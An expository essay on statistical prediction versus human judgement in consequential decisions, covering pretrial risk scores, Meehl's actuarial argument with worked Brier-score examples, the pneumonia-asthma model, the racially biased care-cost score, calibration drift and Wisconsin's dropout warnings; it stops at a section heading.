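# Statistical Prediction and Human Judgement in Consequential Decisions

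## The question and the terms it needs

Statistical prediction means estimating what will happen in a new case from records of what happened in earlier ones. Courts use it when deciding who may wait for trial at home, hospitals when deciding whom to treat first, and lenders and benefits agencies when deciding whom to pay. Researchers have compared such predictions with the opinions of officials and doctors since the 1920s.

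In Dane County, Wisconsin, a person under arrest comes before a judge for a first appearance. The judge can accept a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court and costs nothing, or demand cash bail, which the arrestee must deposit to be released. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the judge has a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes speaks briefly about the arrestee's job, family and years in the county, and the prosecutor sometimes adds more information. In some cases the judge also has a printout with a risk score.

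The score comes from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed from about 750,000 past cases. Four American states use it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page by APPR, which supports courts in using the tool. The PSA uses nine factors covering age, criminal record, the current charge and past court appearances, but not race or gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, for the chances of a missed court date and a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for new violence. In Dane County, a local formula then turned the scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail, which the judge could accept, change or ignore.

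The judge and the formula often disagreed. In a field trial that began in 2017, the clerk's office gave the judge the printout only when the case number ended in an even digit, so the choice of which decisions the score could influence was close to random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data from 1,891 of these cases. In 943 of them the judge did not see the printout, and in 284 of those (30%) the judge's decision differed from the formula's recommendation, according to the paper's preprint (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024). In 195 of the 284, the formula recommended cash bail and the judge did not require it.

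Should the score have decided those 284 cases? If not, could it have made the judge reconsider them? In Fox Business' *Judging by algorithm*, supporters of such scores say they limit prejudice, while critics fear they make judging rote. Both sides seem to be worried about decisions that nobody has thought through, but they disagree on whether the scores prevent or cause them.

### Decisions, rules and judgement

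A consequential decision is one that seriously affects someone's liberty, health, income or safety. Examples include bail decisions, diagnoses, refusals of benefits and dismissals from work.

A statistical rule is any procedure, from a points table to a neural network, that uses patterns in past cases to turn recorded data into a prediction. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) distinguishes such rules from the wider class of mechanical rules. An income threshold for a tax credit is mechanical, since a computer can apply it, but it is not statistical, because a legislature chose it and it does not use past cases to predict anything.

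Human judgement is a person's own weighing of a case, including facts and values that nobody has given to a formula. If the defence lawyer mentions that the arrestee starts a job on Monday, the judge learns a fact that the PSA doesn't record. The judge also has to decide how much risk a court should accept to keep an unconvicted person out of jail, which isn't a prediction. Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book claimed that statistical rules predict at least as well as clinicians on average, deliberately defined the term loosely. As Recht reads him, it covers anything "informal" that goes on in a specialist's head.

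A reflexive choice is a decision made quickly from habit, mood or a first impression, without weighing the particular case. It can be hard to distinguish from judgement, because a judge who thought hard about a case may sign the same order as one who only glanced at the charges. Some settings probably make reflexive choices more likely. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial in four Utah counties where judges made the first release decision from paper files, with no live hearing, while also ruling on whether the police had grounds for the arrest. Such files don't show how long the judge thought about the decision. The distinction still matters, because a reason to interrupt reflexive choices is not necessarily a reason to replace judgement.

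### Three roles for a machine

A machine decides when its output settles the matter and no person weighs the case. It advises when a person sees the output before deciding, as the Dane County judge did with the printout. It checks when the person decides first and the system, called a machine check, then compares that decision with its own output and prompts the person to reconsider if the two differ.

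A score's usefulness in each of the three roles depends on more than its accuracy. Suppose a judge gets 20 of 100 bail decisions wrong, a score gets 25 wrong, and both are wrong in 5 of the same cases. If the score replaces the judge, errors rise from 20 to 25. If it is used as a check, the judge is prompted to reconsider the 35 cases where the two differ, and the score is right in 15 of those. A judge who changed only those 15 decisions would finish with 5 errors. One who always deferred to the score would finish with 25, and one who never did would stay at 20. The value of the check therefore depends mostly on whether the person using it changes the right decisions.

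The Dane County score performed differently in different roles. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the recommendation to the judge made no significant difference to how often the judge's bail decisions were mistaken, but that following the recommendation automatically would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The data are interim, and the paper uses them to illustrate its method. The trial did not test the score as a check, because it did not have the judge record a decision before seeing the score. About two-thirds of the 284 disagreements in such a check would have pushed the judge towards cash bail.

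Advising and checking use the same output and differ only in whether it comes before or after the person's own judgement. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked volunteers to assess defendants with help from a supposed AI system. The system's wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when they came before the volunteers' own judgement than when they came after it. One likely reason is anchoring, the habit of starting from the first figure one sees and adjusting too little.

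The order in which a judge decides and sees the score also limits what can be learned afterwards. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that when a judge who has seen the score agrees with it, the judge's unaided decision stays unknown. When the score is used as a check, the judge decides before seeing it, so the unaided decision is on record. Roles also matter outside courts. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the result in its title for teams assessing whether social-science research could be reproduced.

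Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite evidence to the contrary. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own view. A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve, or can change, each decision it proposes.

That last phrase can mislead. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. An official receives its assessment and presses a button to confirm or modify it, without ever stating their own view. The system provides advice here and does not check any decision the official has made, even though the official appears to be a safeguard on the system.

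### Two kinds of error and the base rate

A yes-or-no prediction can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a warning about something that would not have happened, and a false negative is a failure to warn about something that did. In the bail case, a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime if released on a signature. A false negative is a signature bond followed by a new arrest. The base rate is how common the event is in the whole group.

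Real figures make the connection clearer. Severson and Ferguson (2024), in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, followed 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico in which the defendant went free before the case ended. The PSA's violence flag appeared in 16.9% of them. New violent charges followed in 8.7% of the flagged cases, 4.0% of the unflagged ones and 4.8% overall. Scaled down to 1,000 cases and rounded, that comes to:

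| | New violent charge | No new violent charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 (correct warnings) | 154 (false positives) | 169 |
| Not flagged | 33 (false negatives) | 798 (correctly unflagged) | 831 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

The flag carries information, since new violent charges were about twice as common with it as without it. Yet 154 of the 169 flags were false positives, and the flag missed 33 of the 48 cases it was meant to catch. The low base rate explains much of the high share of false positives. With only 48 events in 1,000 cases, even a modest rate of false alarms among the other 952 produces far more false flags than correct ones. If violent charges followed in 200 cases per 1,000, and the flag caught the same share of them and raised false alarms at the same rate, about a third of the flags would be correct instead of one in eleven.

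Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. The flag sorts 813 of the 1,000 cases correctly, while a rule that never flagged anybody would get 952 right and be useless. Which error is worse is a value judgement that a table can't settle, though it can show the consequences of each answer. If a court detained everyone with a flag, then for each person who would have faced a new violent charge, it would hold about ten who would not have. The PSA's supporters do not propose this. APPR states that the assessment does not recommend detention, and in 2023 Bernalillo County removed the wording in its local release guide that suggested detention.

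The table leaves out everyone who stayed in jail. Severson and Ferguson had to exclude 9,901 cases in which the defendant spent no time in the community, because those cases could not show whether the prediction was right. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, in which the judge's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. A false positive that ends in detention therefore looks the same as a correct warning. The outcome column is also a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. It counts charges, but some violence never leads to a charge, and some charges are unfounded.

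### What counts as a machine

The word "machine" covers systems that differ considerably in the data they can use and in how fully their results can be explained. A points table such as the PSA adds up fixed, published points for nine factors, so its score can be explained completely. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells courts to show the person's result on each factor in every report, so a defence lawyer can find a wrongly recorded conviction that raised the score. The table cannot take account of information outside those factors, such as a job the person is about to start.

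Machine-learning scores come from programs that work out their own weights from past cases, often using hundreds of recorded quantities or the pixels of a scan. These programs can pick up combinations that nobody would have thought to put in a table. But their scores are harder to explain, because a large model has no short list of points, and the explanations developers attach to it are usually approximations made after the fact.

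Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can process ordinary prose, so the police affidavit and the lawyer's remarks also become data. Recht makes the same observation about medicine, where these models can now process detailed patient records. A language model can also generate fluent reasons for its answer on request, but these are further output and may not describe what produced the answer. It is an unusual statistical rule because its patterns come from text in general, and it may not have been trained on any past bail cases paired with their outcomes. Findings about tables fitted to known outcomes may therefore not apply to it.

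The reliability of a general-purpose AI system is also hard to predict from one task to the next. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems as excelling at some difficult tasks while failing at simpler ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues had Llama 3, an openly available language model, make the Dane County bail decisions, and it did worse than the judge. Llama 3 is only one model, released in 2024, so this result is weak evidence about its successors.

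### The kinds of evidence

Accuracy comparisons use cases with known outcomes to test whether a person or a rule predicted better. They are relevant to whether a machine should decide, but they cannot show how a judge uses a score. They are also weaker evidence when the decision prevents some outcomes from being observed, a problem called selective labels.

Laboratory experiments are the better source on why people use advice badly, because they can vary one thing at a time, as Agudo and colleagues did with the order of events. The 150 participants in their first experiment were members of the public who read case summaries online, and their answers had no effect on whether anyone was jailed. Field trials use the machine in real decisions and randomly assign which cases get it. They give the strongest evidence on what a machine changes, but only for the place, tool and role tested.

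Observation of systems already in use covers many more cases over many more years, but it is weak evidence about causes. In Bernalillo County, the share of defendants who missed court rose from 19.7% before the Covid-19 pandemic to 33.5% after it. Severson and Ferguson attribute most of the rise to a 2022 state supreme court order that required defendants to attend additional hearings, which gave them more hearings to miss. Someone who didn't know about the order could easily blame the rise on an outdated score or a court that had become careless.

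Official inquiries can obtain internal documents and testimony, and can reconstruct how a particular system did harm. They usually start from a disaster, so they can't show how common disasters are. Laws set out what a society demands of the people who review machine decisions, and surveys record what the public says it would accept. Only experiments and observation can establish whether reviewers with heavy caseloads do what the law demands.

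## Why a formula usually beats a judge on average

When a judge and a formula disagree about an arrestee, the court can make only one order. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, give the example of an applicant to dental school. If an equation predicts that he will do well and the dean's committee predicts from the same file that he will do poorly, the school cannot both admit and reject him. It seems sensible to follow whichever has been right more often. Paul Meehl argued in his 1954 book that, for one class of questions, people would hardly ever be right more often than a formula.

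### The conditions of Meehl's argument

Meehl limited his claim to certain conditions. According to Recht, the question must have a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will commit another crime if released. The clinician and the formula must have the same data, in a form that a machine can process, and the basis for comparing them must be their average success over many cases. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

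A formula can use a clinician's impressions as well as test scores, since Meehl separated the kind of data from the way of combining them. Grove and Meehl describe a scale that Wittman published in 1941 for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It had 30 items, some as speculative as a psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff did so for 52% and 49%. The psychiatrists evidently noticed useful things, since impressions like theirs went into the scale, but they were much worse than the scale at combining them.

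A first appearance in Dane County meets most of Meehl's conditions, but not the condition that the judge and the formula have the same data, because the judge hears the lawyers and the PSA uses only nine factors. Whether the judge can beat the formula depends on how the judge uses the extra information.

### Whether a group's rate applies to one person

In the 1940s it was not obvious that a group's record could support a prediction about one of its members. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, denied it in 1942. He wrote that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, this does not mean that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, that delinquent is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could predict which.

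The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered the same complaint in medicine ten years later. If every patient is unique, he replied, a doctor's experience is as useless as a statistician's table, because that experience also comes from other patients. A doctor who prefers a treatment because it worked before is relying on a rate, even if the rate comes from only two or three cases.

Hill's reply works well against a clinician who appeals to experience. Allport appealed instead to the causes in one particular life, but nobody knows all of them. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, who can choose a revolver with five rounds or one with a single round. The position of the cylinder may already determine the result, as Allport would insist, but the prisoner can't see it and would be mad to ignore the odds.

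Choosing the group remains difficult. Grove and Meehl use Meehl's own chance of dying within the year as an example. Insurers have a rate for white men of 75. It rises for those with his damaged heart valve, falls for those who also walk five miles a day and have given up smoking, and rises again for those who also have his enlarged heart. Each figure is correct for its own group. Narrower groups resemble the person more closely but contain fewer cases, so their rates are less stable, and no calculation determines how narrow the group should be. *Actuarial Expertise*, an essay on what Meehl's findings mean for actuaries, treats such choices as matters of judgement that nobody can reliably hand to an algorithm.

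### Recht's derivation

Recht argues that the formula wins so regularly because the method of scoring nearly guarantees it. He adapts a standard argument from decision theory that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s.

Take N people. Each person i has recorded data xᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. A forecaster gives each one a prediction pᵢ. Before anyone knows the outcomes, the forecaster and the critics agree on a penalty S(p, y) for predicting p when the outcome turns out to be y. The forecaster's score is the average penalty, so lower is better:

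average score = (1/N) · Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

Now sort the people into groups with identical data. Meehl's rules require one prediction, pₓ, for everyone in group x, since the data give no reason to treat its members differently. Let nₓ be the number of people in the group and qₓ the share of them who reoffended. That share incurs the penalty S(pₓ, 1) and the rest incur S(pₓ, 0), so the same average becomes:

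average score = Σₓ (nₓ/N) · [qₓ · S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) · S(pₓ, 0)]

Each group has its own bracket, so the forecaster can minimise each one separately. Apart from the agreed penalty, the only fact in a bracket is qₓ, the group's outcome rate. The best prediction for a group therefore depends on nothing else about its members, because grouping them left out their individual details.

Recht uses the term *metrical determinism* for the idea that choosing how to measure success also determines which procedure is best. Once a clinician agrees to be judged on average performance, the best strategy is to behave like a statistician.

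The derivation shows that a judge who relies only on the recorded data cannot beat the true rates, and the Brier score measures how much worse the judge's predictions can be. But the derivation finds those rates after every outcome is known. A real formula has to estimate them from earlier cases and, as Recht acknowledges, may estimate them badly. The derivation therefore doesn't prove that any actual formula beats any actual judge.

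The Brier score is the mean squared error of a probability. For one group it works out as:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is the same whatever the forecaster predicts. The term (p − q)² is the cost of straying from the group's rate, and it disappears when p equals q. Suppose that ten people have the same data and seven of them reoffend. Four forecasters would score as follows:

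| Forecast | Total penalty for ten people | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for everyone | 7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.10 | 0.210 |
| 0.5 or 0.9 at random | 7 × 0.13 + 3 × 0.53 = 2.50 (expected) | 0.250 |
| 0 for one person, correctly, and 0.7 for the rest | 7 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.61 | 0.161 |
| 0 for three people, correctly for one, and 0.7 for the rest | 5 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 + 2 × 1 = 3.43 | 0.343 |

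The formula that gives everyone 0.7 beats the judge who alternates at random. It would probably still do so if a statistician had estimated the rate from only ten earlier cases, because sampling error would add about 0.021 to the score on average, roughly half of what the random judge loses.

Allport's perfectly informed observer would make no prediction errors. Allport was therefore right that a 70% reoffending rate leaves something to discover about each person, and a judge who correctly identifies one person who will not reoffend has discovered a little of it.

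### Broken legs

That judge succeeds by making exceptions to the rule that people with the same data get the same prediction. Meehl gave an example of how this can be sensible. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A clinician who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero and be right. Meehl accepted this, but he demanded that somebody count all of a clinician's exceptions, including the ones that turn out badly.

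The judge who made three exceptions in the table was right about one of them, and could truthfully describe that non-reoffender as someone the formula would have misjudged. But the other two people the judge put at zero went on to reoffend, and each added 1 point to the judge's error score instead of 0.09. Moving a forecast from 0.7 to 0 reduces the error by 0.49 when the exception is right and increases it by 0.91 when it is wrong, so a judge has to be right more than 65% of the time to gain anything, and this judge was right only a third of the time.

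The judge's feeling that these three were different carried almost no information. Two of the three reoffended (67%), compared with five of the other seven (71%). An exception is also a prediction, so its success rate can be recorded with the others. A statistician could add "the judge thinks this one is different" to the facts about each person, and on these figures would lower the forecast from 0.71 to 0.67 for anyone the judge thought different. Meehl ended his book by saying that "always the actuary will have the final word", and this seems to be what he meant.

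Grove and Meehl turn this into an argument about clinicians in general. Each of a clinician's yes-or-no predictions either matches the formula's or departs from it. Where they match, both have the same success rate. If the clinician were usually right in the departures, the clinician would be more accurate overall. Published comparisons seldom find clinicians more accurate, so their departures must usually fail to improve accuracy.

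The broken leg is a misleading model for most of these departures, because anyone can see the man's hip cast and knows it will keep him at home. When a Dane County defence lawyer mentions a job starting on Monday, the judge may have no way of checking, and plenty of people with jobs reoffend. A closer equivalent to the broken leg would be an arrestee who will spend the months before trial in a hospital bed.

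But this argument covers all departures from the formula taken together, and Grove and Meehl recognise that some kinds may still help. Clinicians may make a few good exceptions for special facts, such as a broken leg, and many bad ones for no particular reason, so that the bad outweigh the good. Telling them to stop making broken-leg exceptions could then make their predictions worse. Grove and Meehl suggest instead that clinicians learn to set a high threshold for overriding the formula, though in 1996 they knew of no study that had examined the matter.

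### Crude weights and noise

Some of clinicians' departures from the formula have nothing to do with special facts about the case. Grove and Meehl give two sources of these departures. Clinicians may give the same facts worse weights than the formula does, and they may apply their own weights inconsistently.

The weights in a formula matter less than one might expect. A formula needs them because it can rarely use a separate rate for every group. Ten yes-or-no factors already produce 1,024 groups, most of which would have too few cases. Instead, the formula usually multiplies each factor by a weight and adds the results. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that such formulas could do well with equal weights. To build one, someone puts every factor on a common scale, decides whether each raises or lowers the prediction, and adds them up. Grove and Meehl cite his work among many studies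 in which equal weights, and even randomly scrambled ones, performed remarkably well.

Changing the weights usually has little effect on how a formula ranks people, because useful factors tend to overlap. If two factors have a correlation of 0.5, a score that counts one of them double has a correlation of about 0.98 with a score that counts them equally. But when Grove and Meehl compared types of formula, those with fitted weights did best and simple sums of raw scores did less well. Even with equal weights, someone must still choose the factors and decide whether each should raise or lower the score, which is often where expertise is needed.

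If crude weights reduce a formula's accuracy so little, a judge with slightly odd priorities shouldn't do much worse than the formula. Inconsistency is a more serious problem. In their 2021 book, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call it noise, meaning unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. Two judges may read the same file and reach different conclusions, and a single judge's conclusion may depend on the time of day or on the previous case.

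The judge who says 0.5 or 0.9 at random is noisy but unbiased. The forecasts average 0.7, the correct rate, but each misses it by 0.2 and so adds 0.04 to the score. The result would be the same if one judge always said 0.5, a colleague always said 0.9, and the arrestee's prospects depended on who was on duty. A formula avoids this loss because it always gives the same output for the same data, though it can be consistently wrong.

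*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a page of extracts from the book, includes a study in which skilled readers of case files rated features of an initial interview. A crude index of those ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with how far the cases later progressed, in 47 cases not used to construct the index. The same readers also made overall predictions from the same interviews, but these had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. The sample is small, but it suggests that the readers observed useful information and went wrong in combining it.

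In another study, Melton had 14 counsellors forecast the grades of 543 new students. Counsellors who knew the equation's forecast before making their own tended to do slightly worse than the equation, though the difference was of borderline significance. The weaker forecasters improved when they could use the table, and caught up with the better ones.

Variation between forecasts sometimes reflects real differences in risk that the recorded data miss. For example, a judge might see 20 people with the same recorded data and forecast a 0.5 chance of reoffending for ten of them and 0.9 for the others. If five of the first ten and nine of the second ten reoffend, the overall rate is still 70%, but the judge scores 0.17 and beats the formula. These forecasts have the same spread as the random judge's, so a court could only tell the two judges apart by recording their forecasts and comparing them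 with what happened.

*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) contrasts Meehl's findings with experiments in which people did very well using simple shortcuts on the kinds of problem they normally meet. It does not resolve the conflict, but one explanation it considers is that clinicians' shortcuts are about as accurate as a human brain can manage with limited time and information. If that is correct, predicting less accurately than a formula is not evidence that a clinician has been careless.

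### If averages are the wrong standard

Recht ends by questioning whether judges and formulas should be compared by their average results. He points out that, for the person a decision affects, its effect on them matters more than its effect on the average. The revolver example does not really answer this, because the prisoner who picks a revolver both takes the risk and gets the benefit of choosing well. When a court jails someone because of a forecast of 0.7, that person is harmed if the forecast is wrong, and other people get most of the benefit if it is right, so the arrestee may have little reason to care about the court's average score.

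Changing the penalty answers part of the complaint. Suppose a court assigns a penalty of 1 to releasing someone who reoffends and a penalty of c to detaining someone who would not have. For a group with a reoffending rate of 0.7, the average penalty per person is 0.7 for release and 0.3c for detention, so the court should release the whole group if c is above about 2.3. A court that considers wrongful detention five times as bad as wrongful release would free all ten people in the example, including the seven reoffenders. But metrical determinism applies to the new penalty too, so once someone has chosen c, the best procedure is again a formula. Someone who objects only that courts take wrongful detention too lightly has a reason to argue for a higher c, but no reason yet to prefer a judge.

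The complaint is stronger when it concerns something other than outcomes. A defendant may value the chance to answer an accusation, or to hear reasons and dispute them, whether or not this improves forecasts. The penalty S(p, y) depends only on the prediction and the outcome, so it leaves these things out. The derivation therefore can't show how much accuracy, if any, a court should give up for them.

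Meehl dismissed the idea that equations dehumanise people. In a 1986 article he wrote that it is unethical to forecast someone's future by an inefficient method that costs perhaps ten times as much, and that feeling warmer about it is "a shabby excuse". This seems a fair reply to a clinician whose immediate job is to predict, but a weaker one to a defendant who wants a hearing. A court could, however, hear the defendant and still use a formula for the forecast.

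### If the future differs from the past

A formula's rates come from earlier cases, so they can go out of date. If the true rate in the ten-person example fell to 0.4 while the formula still gave 0.7, its score would worsen to 0.33, and a judge who knew nothing and said 0.5 for everyone would beat it with 0.25. Recht replies that Meehl's conditions cover this, since the formula must be given any news of a change that the clinician gets, and without news the clinician can't adjust either. In practice this is probably too generous to the formula, because a clinician can respond to news on the day it arrives, while a statistician may need months of new cases to estimate the new rate.

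The decision can also change the rate. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* singles out an objection by the legal scholar Sonja Starr, that a person's risk of reoffending under current conditions is not the same as how that risk depends on the sentence. A judge choosing between two sentences needs to know how the risk would differ between them, and a table of past rates may not contain that information.

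### What Meehl left to clinicians

Recht says that the many readers who took Meehl to be arguing for the abolition of clinicians misread him, and that Meehl corrected them in 1957 and again in 1986. Meehl's 1954 book was already cautious. He found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict one was, and the formula did at least about as well as the clinician in all but one. Yet he declined to generalise as strongly as an earlier researcher had, and asked for work on which situations suited each method. He also complained that the studies gave too little information about their clinicians' skill.

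According to Recht, Meehl hoped that clinicians would let formulas make the predictions that have a few possible answers, and so have more time for everything else, including the observations that a formula needs as its data. Bishop and Trout go further, arguing that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence, and that some should turn over their caseload to a formula simple enough for a bright eight-year-old. They add, however, that discovering the formula takes some expertise.

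## How a reliable pattern can still lead to a bad decision

Meehl's argument is about predicting recorded outcomes. Starr's objection, that a judge needs to know how each sentence would change the risk, applies equally to decisions in hospitals and schools. A statistical rule can predict recorded outcomes very well and still be a dangerous guide to decisions, even when the arithmetic is correct.

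### Past treatment can hide a danger

In the mid-1990s an American research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The plan was to predict each patient's chance of dying, admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

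Another program in the project produced readable rules, including one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying among pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have put them in great danger.

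Better arithmetic wouldn't help, because the group's outcome rate qₓ in Recht's derivation depends on the treatment the group received:

qₓ = P(death | data x, the care such patients received)

The hospital needed a different quantity:

P(death | data x, treatment at home)

For many patients the two may be close, but for asthmatics they differed greatly. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics among them would also have had intensive care. Caruana (2022) adds, in the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that a model with this pattern is good for a health insurer but needs repair before it guides treatment. Presumably the insurer only wants to know how patients fare under the usual care.

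The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew how to fix the asthma problem, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, because a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible but still readable model to 14,199 of the project's patients. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patterns have the same cause as the asthma pattern. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than that of the less readable methods they tried, so using a readable model did not reduce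 accuracy on these data.

Deleting the asthma term, or making it raise the predicted risk, can repair such a model. It is harder to decide how far to raise the risk, because few asthmatics in the records would have gone without intensive care. The repair depends on medical knowledge from outside the data. The researchers caught the pattern before any trial, so the case doesn't show how often similar patterns go unnoticed.

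### Cost in place of illness

American health systems run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so many systems use a commercial score to help choose patients. Such tools assess about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one of these tools at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

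The score did not use race. It predicted a patient's medical costs for the year, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than White patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer access to care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors may all contribute. A score that predicts these costs correctly will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

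To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The Black share of automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new scores on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The top 3% of patients under each score looked like this:

| Target of the score | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
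|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The scores differ by less than five percentage points in the cost or illness they capture, but by almost thirteen in the share of Black patients. Someone who compared only their accuracy could easily have thought that the choice of target didn't matter.

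A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. Even a specialist's diagnosis is less certain than a dataset makes it appear. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses multiple myeloma, a blood cancer whose diagnosis depends partly on whether abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the bone marrow. Experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells. If a dataset records only the majority's answer, it hides this disagreement, and a model's 94% accuracy on that dataset is its rate of agreement with a professional convention.

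### When the population changes

A rule's accuracy has two parts that can worsen at different speeds. Discrimination, measured by AUC, is how well the rule ranks people from low to high risk. Calibration is how well its stated risks match what happens. If a rule is well calibrated, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk have the event.

In a 2017 study of calibration drift, Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models to predict kidney injury among patients in American veterans' hospitals, then tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before. But they increasingly overestimated the risks, and the regression models did so more than some of the machine-learning ones.

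Whether an inaccurate risk estimate matters depends on how a hospital uses it. If the hospital always treats the 50 patients at highest risk, only the ranking matters. But suppose it treats everyone with an estimated risk above 10%, and the true risk in some group falls from 12% to 8% while the model still predicts 12%. The hospital will keep treating the whole group even though its true risk is now below the threshold, and the AUC may not reveal the error because it measures only how well the model ranks patients.

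In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four common types of model on 32 datasets from health care, transport, finance and weather. Quality declined over time in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset, though that figure doesn't show how large the declines were. There is probably no general rule for how long a model stays accurate, since a new law or an epidemic can cause in a month the deterioration that took years in the veterans' hospitals. The court order that raised the rate of missed hearings in Bernalillo County was a change of this sort.

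The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent cases, but if officials have been acting on the old model's predictions, the outcomes of those cases partly reflect decisions those predictions influenced.

### An accurate warning with no plan attached

From 2012 to 2023 Wisconsin's education department gave schools a risk score for each pupil in grades six to nine, to help them prevent dropouts. The Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each pupil. It averaged the best of many candidate models, according to *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020). But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the department never gave schools guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did with them.

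In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated nearly a decade of the state's system for predicting which pupils would drop out. Its scores ranked pupils accurately by risk. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

One reason is that the pupils most likely to drop out are not necessarily the ones whom a school can help most. The benefit of helping someone is a difference between two risks:

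benefit = P(drops out | no help) − P(drops out | help)

Suppose tutoring would reduce one pupil's risk from 80% to 78% and another's from 40% to 20%. A school with one tutoring place should give it to the second pupil, but a list ranked by risk puts the first pupil at the top. Choosing from that list assumes that the pupils at highest risk will benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the same assumption in health care, where hospitals suppose that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from a programme.

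Perdomo and colleagues also argue that Wisconsin may not have needed individual scores. Dropouts were so concentrated in certain schools and districts that using students' schools to decide whom to help would have worked about as well. A legislature that wanted more graduates might have done better to fund those schools than to refine the predictions.

Early warnings can help when a school has a way to act on them. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence from Faria and colleagues (2017) that early warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. The programme in that experiment included a procedure for staff to choose help for flagged pupils and follow their progress. It is hard to separate the effect of the predictions from that of the procedure, but Wisconsin supplied only the predictions.

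### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

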